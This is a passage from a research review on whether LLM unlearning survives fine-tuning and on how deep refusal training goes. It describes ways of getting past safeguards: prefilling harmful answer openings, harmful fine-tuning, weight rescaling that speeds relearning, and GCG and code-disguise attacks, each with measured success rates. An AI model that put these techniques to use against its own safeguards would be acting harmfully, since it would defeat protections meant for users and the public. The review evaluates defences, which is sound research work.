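where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose c · σₖ² is 0.03 for a dominant direction. Fine-tuning then reverses 95% of the change in 100 steps. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3% in 100 steps and needs 10,000 to reach 95%. On this formula, unlearning along minor directions delays recovery by a known factor but doesn't prevent it. The paper adds an argument that recovery could stall even with unlimited steps, because minor directions carry details specific to individual texts, which other texts cannot restore. Both arguments treat training as approximately linear.

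The resulting method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. It can be added to other methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. MLP Breaking can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common patterns out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy in percent after unlearning and then after fine-tuning.

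| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| The same, sharpness-aware | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| The same, with MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

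The methods in the bottom three rows improve on those in the previous section and barely reduce general knowledge. But much of the improvement comes from CIR. Without it, cybersecurity accuracy returned to 55.8% with MLP Breaking, and adding MCU lowered that only to 52.0%. Adding MCU to CIR also helped on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and the benefit persisted when the researchers compared versions that had forgotten equally well before fine-tuning.

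MCU and sharpness-aware training performed more similarly than the paper suggests. The paper calls the gains from sharpness-aware training limited and inconsistent, and omits them from its main results. The full results pair each technique with four base methods on three sets of facts. Accuracy after fine-tuning was lower with sharpness-aware training in six of the twelve cases and with MCU in the other six. One row of scores for sharpness-aware training is identical for cybersecurity and historical dates, so at least one is probably a copying error. MCU was more consistent. It improved on the base method in all twelve cases, while sharpness-aware training did worse than the base method in two.

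The final test sets were also small, with about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions out of the 203 and 144 in the filtered benchmark. A single biology question changed the score by more than three percentage points. The researchers chose the number of directions to remove partly by looking at accuracy after fine-tuning, which favours their method, though other choices gave similar results except at the lowest setting for biology.

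They also tried an attack tailored to MCU, in which the attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. It raised cybersecurity accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7%. They describe this as a strictly stronger threat than ordinary fine-tuning, yet ordinary fine-tuning had brought MCU to 31.6%. An attacker who already had the original model would also have no reason to attack the unlearned one.

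### A certificate for a different change

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, offer what they call a durability certificate. It concerns quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model earns the certificate if its accuracy on the material it was meant to forget stays below a threshold ε at each of three levels of precision:

accuracy on the forgotten questions after rounding to precision p ≤ ε, for p = 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit.

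This definition sets the fine-tuning budget at zero steps. Its purpose is still sensible, because simulated 4-bit rounding partly undid several unlearning methods on questions about fictional authors. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on these questions to 2.8%, but rounding raised it to 26.2%. Khan and Sohel's method trains the model to forget both at full precision and under simulated rounding. It passed at all three levels with each of three random seeds.

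In a separate test of fine-tuning, Khan and Sohel trained each model for 50 steps on 200 samples of general instructions unrelated to the invented authors. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 43.6% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent and from 1.1% to 22.2% in the one unlearned with a method called SalUn. With the new method, accuracy fell from 4.0% to zero.

The certified model, however, correctly answered only 4.5% of the questions it was supposed to retain, compared with 52.1% after gradient ascent. A model with almost no abilities left would pass the certificate, and might well pass the fine-tuning check too. Khan and Sohel acknowledge the loss of retained accuracy and call the result an existence proof, not a system ready for deployment. A milder setting kept accuracy on the retained questions at 31.7%, but accuracy on the forgotten questions was 27.5% and the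 model failed the certificate. The fine-tuning check reports only accuracy on the forgotten questions, so although those answers stayed hidden after the 50 steps, it cannot show whether the model otherwise worked.

The 8-bit part of the certificate is also a problem, because the simulated 8-bit rounding probably disables the model. One model in the comparison had forgotten almost nothing and still answered 63.6% of the questions. It scored 61.3% after 4-bit rounding but zero after simulated 8-bit rounding, although finer rounding should do less harm. In another test, which merged the fine-tuned changes into the base model before using standard quantization software, 4-bit rounding did not bring back any of the forgotten answers. The weakness and the fix are therefore both specific to one way of storing and deploying a model.

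### A method whose developers reported failure

The strongest contrast comes from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (February 2026), which does not claim durability. Its method, K-FADE, estimates how strongly the model's output on ordinary text reacts to each possible change in the weights. It then chooses the change that does most to suppress the unwanted text for a given disturbance to everything else. The update is

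θ + η · G⁻¹ · ∇L,

where ∇L is the direction that suppresses the unwanted text fastest, G measures the reaction on ordinary text and η sets the step size. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about as far as RMU did, and changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions less.

The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, with eight texts per batch. They used three kinds of text: general Wikipedia articles, harmless virology and biology papers, and a small part of the hazardous material. No tested method withstood all three, and nearly all the biology performance returned. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text alone restored the original scores of models unlearned with the competing methods. K-FADE withstood Wikipedia text best but failed against the harmless biology papers.

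Testing K-FADE only by fine-tuning it on unrelated text would have made it look much more durable than it is. DurableUn's fine-tuning check used only unrelated text and ran for a quarter as many steps.

For a company that keeps its weights private, the same experiments had a more encouraging result. K-FADE makes it cheap to repeat the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, because the company can save the original change and add it again:

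new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − base weights).

This restored part of the unlearning even after training on the hazardous texts, and it worked better with K-FADE than with the other methods. It does not help once the weights are public.

### Keeping the material out of pretraining

All these methods are meant to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered texts about biological threats out of the pretraining data, the large collection of text from which a language model first learns. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full collection, so they could compare models that differed mainly in their training data.

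O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models pretrained on filtered data on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance, more than ten times that of existing methods applied after pretraining, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities. This durability claim is the best supported of those considered here, because the fine-tuning budget was by far the largest, the attack used closely related data, and the comparison included models trained on the excluded material.

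O'Brien and colleagues also state that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering doesn't remove the model's ability to read and reason about new text, so they recommend combining it with other defences. A developer also has to decide what to exclude before training begins, which makes the method unsuitable for repairing an existing model.

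In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged this result. They took one filtered and one unfiltered model from the original study and fine-tuned both on hazardous biology questions for 293 steps, using three random seeds. They also repeated the fine-tuning after rescaling some weights. The rescaling leaves the model's answers unchanged, apart from rounding, but changes how quickly fine-tuning takes effect.

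| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling closed the gap on the questions used for training. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it take 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy on those questions, compared with 150 for the ordinary filtered model. In their introduction, the researchers conclude that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way the weights express the model's function.

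Their data do not support such a broad conclusion. A model can memorise the questions it is trained on, so held-out questions are a better measure of usable knowledge. On those, the filtered model was still 6.0 points behind after rescaling, down from 14.7, though with three seeds the true gap could be larger or smaller. The comparison also adjusts the filtered model for speed but not the unfiltered one. It covers 293 steps on benchmark questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000 steps on related text. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues restrict the finding to these runs and this budget.

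The re-test still narrows the claim about filtering. An attacker can remove some of the resistance measured with one training procedure by changing how the weights are expressed, which takes almost no effort. Evaluators who want to claim durability against a capable attacker now have to test against such changes.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and a developer may discover only afterwards that the model has learned something it should not have. As a compromise, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed distilling the model after unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn the teacher's visible behaviour without acquiring the knowledge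 that unlearning suppressed but did not remove.

Their first experiment shows why the fresh start matters. They took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate another model that had never received it. This should be an ideal form of unlearning, since the imitated model behaves exactly as intended. A few steps of fine-tuning still reversed it, because the imitation training had changed the model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability.

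The practical version, UNDO, adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged one. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. On small-scale language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions, but they don't claim that it matched filtering there. Because UNDO used more than half the compute of full retraining, developers would also need to compare it with retraining on filtered data.

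### Why removing the information does not guarantee slow recovery

Filtering and distillation both aim to produce a model that no longer contains the unwanted information. Rosati and colleagues prove, with an example small enough to check by hand, that such a model will not necessarily be slow to acquire it.

Suppose the input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y equals X. The model has a single weight a and outputs Z = aX. Its developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero. The output therefore contains no information about Y, which means the mutual information I(Y; Z) is zero.

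An attacker now fine-tunes the model on correct examples. Because X² = 1, the loss on every example is

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)².

The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves the weight to a = 1. The output then equals X, so a model that started with no information about the answers now gets every one right.

The released model did not contain the answer, but its input had everything needed to compute it, and one example supplied the missing connection. Similarly, a model without any hazardous biology might have enough general biology to learn the rest with a little training. It would be relearning the hazardous material rather than recovering it, so knowledge can return very quickly even after it has been completely removed.

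A second example shows that the amount of information cannot settle the matter in the other direction either. Let the output be abX, with two weights. Both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (a, b) = (0, 0) give an output of zero and contain no information about Y. From the first, one step of gradient descent leads to (1, 1) and a perfect score. From the second, both slopes are zero and the weights never move. An evaluator who measured only the information would give the two models the same rating, although one fails immediately and the other withstands this particular attack forever. (A small random change to the weights would be enough to set the second one moving.)

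The same problem can arise with realistic unlearning objectives. Rosati and colleagues consider a layer that computes Wφ(x) + b from fixed features φ(x) and is trained to output a constant u for every input, much as RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed target. Setting W = 0 and b = u achieves this perfectly and removes all information about the answer. But the effect of a small change in W depends only on φ(x), which is the same as before, so the layer keeps all of its capacity to relearn the answer.

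In an experiment on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, a copy that had learned a task and then undergone unlearning took about 252 steps to relearn it. A copy that had never learned the task took only about 75, but it was also worse at the material both copies were supposed to know. In a single paired run, rescaling the unlearned model without changing its output reduced the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

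Fine-tuning cannot raise a model's accuracy on a fact above guessing if the released weights and the fine-tuning data together contain no information about that fact. The test with independent facts relies on this guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds when the attacker's data contain the missing information or something from which the model can infer it, as they usually would if the attacker wanted to restore a dangerous ability.

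Rosati and colleagues present their theorem as a limit on certification and accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker. To guarantee that an attack needs a minimum number of fine-tuning steps, a developer would have to bound the progress that every permitted attack can make throughout training. Measurements at release cannot provide that bound alone, because fine-tuning can change the model's internal features and therefore how fast it learns.

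## How deep trained refusal goes

Refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, the ordinary safeguard that developers had hoped unlearning would improve on. They measure it with benchmarks of harmful requests, in which the model responds in full to each request and people or another AI model judge whether the response is harmful.

In *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released models, Meta tested the chat models on about 2,000 hostile prompts (1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations). Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more meant no safety violation, even if the answer was unhelpful. Meta reported a low violation percentage at every model size, but warned that the results depend on the prompts, guidelines and individual raters. A model that refused everything would also do well on this measure, so *The Llama 3 Herd of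 Models* (2024) pairs the violation rate with a false refusal rate, measured on borderline prompts.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) criticize national cybersecurity agencies for recommending refusal training as a countermeasure to attacks, as if it reliably made a model safe.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to doubt this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. (Qi was also the first author of the re-evaluation of tamper-resistant training in the previous section.) They call a model's safety alignment shallow if training has changed the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. The base model is the pretrained model before any training to follow instructions or refuse.

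A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probabilities depend on the request and everything written so far. Training can therefore make a refusal almost certain at the start of an answer without changing what the model would write if the answer started differently.

### Comparing the models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They used the 330 harmful instructions of a benchmark called HEx-PHI, and obtained a harmful answer to each from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position k, they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. They then measured how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token were, using the KL divergence:

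D(k) = sum over tokens v of p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability the chat model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability the base model gives it.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with invented probabilities. At the first position, the chat model assigns 95% to a token that begins a refusal and 5% to one that begins an answer, while the base model assigns 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.95 · ln(9.5) + 0.05 · ln(0.056), or about 1.99. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model assigns 88% to the token that continues it and 12% to the alternative, while the base model assigns 90% and 10%. The divergence there is about 0.002, which means safety training has barely changed the probabilities at that position.

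For both pairs of real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This fits the idea of shallow alignment but does not establish it. As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures the size of a difference, not whether it makes the model safer. They also cite earlier work in which the difference between base and chat models shrank after the first few tokens outside safety too. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked at which tokens the base model still favoured after safety training, and found mostly formatting and punctuation. Some of the divergence is therefore probably about style.

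### Changing the opening of an answer

Two behavioural tests provide better evidence. In one, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with a refusal. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI instructions that then led to a harmful answer. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score on a five-point harm scale.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
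|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions scored 0% and 2.1% without a supplied refusal opening. When given the longest opening, models without safety training looked almost as safe. Pretraining text seldom contains a refusal followed by the refused help, so a base model given the start of a refusal keeps refusing. The chat models began nearly all their answers with a refusal, and Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases.

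This shows that a refusal at the start is nearly enough to make a model look safe, but it doesn't show that safety training did nothing else. To check that, Qi and colleagues ran the reverse test, making the chat model continue from the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models with a low violation percentage in Meta's report, produced harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens and 57.0% when given the first forty. Safety training had evidently done little to change how the model continued a harmful answer.

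Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods never give a model a reason to learn more than how to refuse at the start of an answer. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. When developers instead reward the model's own good answers, it soon learns to open with a refusal when a request is harmful, so it rarely produces a bad start that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical version of the argument. If a base model tends to continue a long enough text in the way it began, the training signal late in an answer is weak from the first update and stays weak.

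The same unevenness appears when fine-tuning removes refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the change at each token position. The loss, the gradients and the shift in the model's probabilities were all largest over the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

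Harmless data had a smaller effect, which also appeared early. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the chat model had also learned to open helpful answers with a stock phrase, and that because the new data lacked this phrase, the first updates sharply changed the opening tokens and may have disturbed refusals too.

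Later studies of other models also found that refusal openings become less likely. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of a refusal opening in five models from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), the safety of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined along with its confidence in the tokens associated with refusal, but this correlation does not show which change caused the other.

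### Why scores on whole answers miss the difference

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful continuation, given that start).

A benchmark estimates only the overall rate of harmful answers, which is the chance that an answer starts badly multiplied by the chance that the model then continues harmfully. Suppose two models each have a 0.1% chance of starting badly. After a bad start, the first continues harmfully 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time, so their overall rates are 0.09% and 0.001%. On a benchmark of 330 requests, the first model has a 74% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.7% chance, so in most cases their scores would be identical. If something other than the model supplies the bad start, their failure rates become 90% and 1%.

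Testing more requests of the same kind would do little to expose the weakness, because the model still generates its own first words and rarely produces an opening that leads to a harmful answer. Hostile prompts, like those in Meta's test, can expose it only if they happen to change how the response begins. A benchmark score is therefore evidence of how often the model gives harmful answers to requests like those tested. It does not show why the rate is low or whether it would stay low if the response began differently.

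### Training a model to recover

If the problem is that models never practise refusing after a bad start, developers can give them that practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary harmless requests. The loss was

α · (average of −log P(refusal, given the request and k tokens of a harmful answer)) + (1 − α) · (average of −log P(original answer, given a harmless request)),

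with α set to 0.2. In half of the harmful examples k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this training. GCG is the automated search for attack text that Li and colleagues used on their unlearned models. In the sampling test, evaluators drew many answers under varied settings and kept the worst.

| Test | Before | After |
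|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, on the benchmark from its original paper | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Repeated sampling, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| An attack that disguises requests as code | 82.5 | 53.5 |

The model lost little general ability. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed.

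Some of this improvement might have come from any extra safety training, since the main comparison was with the original model, which received none. A further experiment partly addresses this by varying the length of the harmful starts used in training. When Qi and colleagues limited these to five tokens, the model still produced harmful answers in 41.8% of cases after a forty-token start. When they allowed up to 100 tokens, the figure was 4.5%. The depth of the training examples therefore accounts for most of the gain on this test, but there is no such comparison for GCG or repeated sampling.

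The same experiment suggests that protection weakens beyond the depth covered in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with much longer harmful starts. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat version. This is a large improvement, but far below the near-complete success at short depths. The result narrows the claim for recovery training to harmful starts not much longer than those used in training.

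The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so an answer that became harmless without an explicit refusal would count as a failure. They were also promoting a competing method, which checks the answer at intervals while the model writes it. They inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and trained a linear probe on the activations at that point, which distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data. Information about the harm was present deep in the answer even when the model did not refuse, so shallow refusal in the output does not mean that the model has stopped representing harmfulness internally.

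Recovery training gave only modest protection against fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, the model with recovery training gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary chat model. When the fine-tuning data tied harmful answers to a trigger phrase, recovery training reduced the rate of harmful answers to prompts with that phrase only from 90.9% to 80.0%.

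### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues designed a different remedy, which limits how far the probabilities of the opening tokens can move. It replaces the usual loss at position t with

−(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · ln(p_new / p_old)),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model being fine-tuned and the original chat model give to the token in the training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the limit. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each update is multiplied by

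2σ(−βₜ · ln(p_new / p_old)).

This factor starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, the factor drops to 0.02 if β is 2 but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training soon stops changing the opening tokens but can change later ones almost freely.

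The method works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, and the authors recommend it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an interface.

They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common technique called warm-up. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, with and without each component.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
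|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

On the harmful datasets, the constrained loss made a large difference, while warm-up alone did not. On the harmless datasets of summaries and database queries, warm-up with the ordinary loss did almost as well as the full method. The main results compare the constrained loss with ordinary fine-tuning without warm-up, and the stronger baseline with warm-up appears only in an appendix. A provider worried about customers accidentally damaging a model's safety might get most of the benefit from warm-up alone.

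Further tests support the focus on the opening tokens. With a weak limit on all tokens, 86.2% of answers were harmful after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. A strong limit on all tokens reduced this to 0.5%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The uneven limit kept accuracy at 37.4%. Gemma lost no accuracy under the same settings.

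*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found limits to protecting fixed token positions. Excluding the first five tokens of every answer from fine-tuning made the model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but less useful, because the opening tokens of harmless answers also contain things worth learning. The study also found shifts towards unsafe behaviour at later positions, including the seventh token. These results count against the idea that the first five tokens contain the whole problem. They do not refute Qi and colleagues' method, which limits how much the tokens change, because excluding tokens outright is cruder.

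*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that its defence recovered 63% to 83% of the lost probability that a response opens with a refusal. But a model whose safety is shallow is also likely to open with a refusal, so this measurement alone cannot show that the restored safety goes deeper than the opening words.

### Do other chat models have the same weakness?

Qi and colleagues write in their abstract that shallow alignment "universally contributes" to several known weaknesses, but in the body of the paper they describe it as common and say it does not explain every weakness. Their token-by-token comparison covers two pairs of models.

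Zhang and colleagues extended the behavioural evidence to more model families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss. On one benchmark, refusal rates fell from close to 100% to below 10% when the response began with 25 tokens of harmful text. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% at 100 tokens. These results support the claim for many chat models available in 2025, but they do not show that it holds for all refusal training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that the evidence comes from selected models and settings.

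Changes in training can also make refusal deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged order of training examples with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Averaged over three models, the staged order suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tested a model trained to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. Its divergence from an unaligned version in the same format was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first tokens. Overwriting the decision still changed the safety of the reply, so part of the weakness may have moved from the first tokens to the decision.

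In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on a few components of the network. Despite the paper's title, this is a separate question from whether refusal depends on the first few tokens. They trained three base models in three ways: imitation of good answers, imitation of answers preceded by written reasoning, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two sets of hostile prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the percentage of harmless requests refused on XSTest.

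| Model and test | Base | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
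| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

The results depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama trained with reasoning gave harmful answers to 6.7% of the StrongREJECT prompts but 45.3% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and the 95% intervals are far apart. A developer who ran only StrongREJECT would have concluded that this training had nearly solved the problem.

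How concentrated refusal was inside the models varied with the architecture and the training method. In Llama trained by imitation, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the dominant effect on refusal. In Gemma, imitation and ORPO both spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method combined well-distributed refusal, undamaged general ability and easy correction through small edits. Other researchers have traced refusal in chat models to a few directions in their activations.

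The comparison between training methods is less controlled than the paper says. The two imitation methods used 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 from a safety dataset. ORPO's lower rates of harmful answers could partly reflect this difference in data. The models were all of similar size. When the researchers ran one of them twice under matched conditions, 7% of its responses to 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The study is good evidence that the internal form of refusal varies, but it neither supports nor refutes the claim about the first few tokens.

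Newer and larger models still refuse less reliably when the form of a request changes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on plain and transformed requests in Chinese. All four had a higher rate of unsafe responses to the transformed requests, by 10.75 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 28.20 for Kimi-K2.5. The two sets of requests differed in their mix of sentence forms, so the transformations may not explain the whole gap.

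### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can reconsider a bad start. If they do, refusal should no longer depend on the first few tokens.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. The answers varied much less when the chain was fixed than when only the prompt was fixed, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses. They then looked for when the outcome was settled, using 32 prompts per model on which different chains led to opposite results. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model refused. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores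 of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers had trained it to reason about safety policies, the outcome formed more gradually.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives reasoning a smaller role. A probe trained on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The text of that token was a far weaker predictor. After the first 20% of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. About 74% of the apparent reversals in the text occurred when the outcome was already at least 95% certain.

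These findings conflict less than they seem to. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the reasoning made a difference, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, many of which may have had an obvious answer. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can predict refusal on an obvious request simply because the request is obvious. Their more worrying result is that reasoning did not help overall. Turning it on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the outcome did change, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

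*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several reasoning models, the internal refusal signal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last tokens before the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds a drop at the start of the reasoning in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, though one of them showed a similar drop on harmless requests. So the definition based on the first few tokens of an answer does not carry over directly to reasoning models. Their refusals can still depend on a short stretch of text, but its position varies from model to model.

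The benefits of extra safety training for reasoning models have also been clearer on plain requests than on difficult ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both had a perfect safety score when a long text stated the harmful aim outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from scattered fragments.

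## Steering with sparse autoencoders compared with prompting

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and, unlike refusal training, leaves its weights unchanged. The experiment that made Zephyr-7B answer the biology questions it had supposedly unlearned used steering. Steering a model towards or away from a concept requires knowing which change to the activations corresponds to that concept. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attracted safety researchers because they seemed able to supply millions of such changes at once, including some for deception and flattery, without labelled examples.

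### From activations to features

A language model handles far more concepts than it has activations in any one layer, so a single activation usually responds to many unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the hypotheses that the model represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the activations in a layer, and that only a few concepts are present at any moment.

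An SAE is a two-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from such directions. Let x be the list of activations at one token. The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i in a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The second layer, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + sum over i of fᵢ(x) · dᵢ.

The weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and b, and the directions dᵢ all come from training, which minimises

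‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum over i of fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖).

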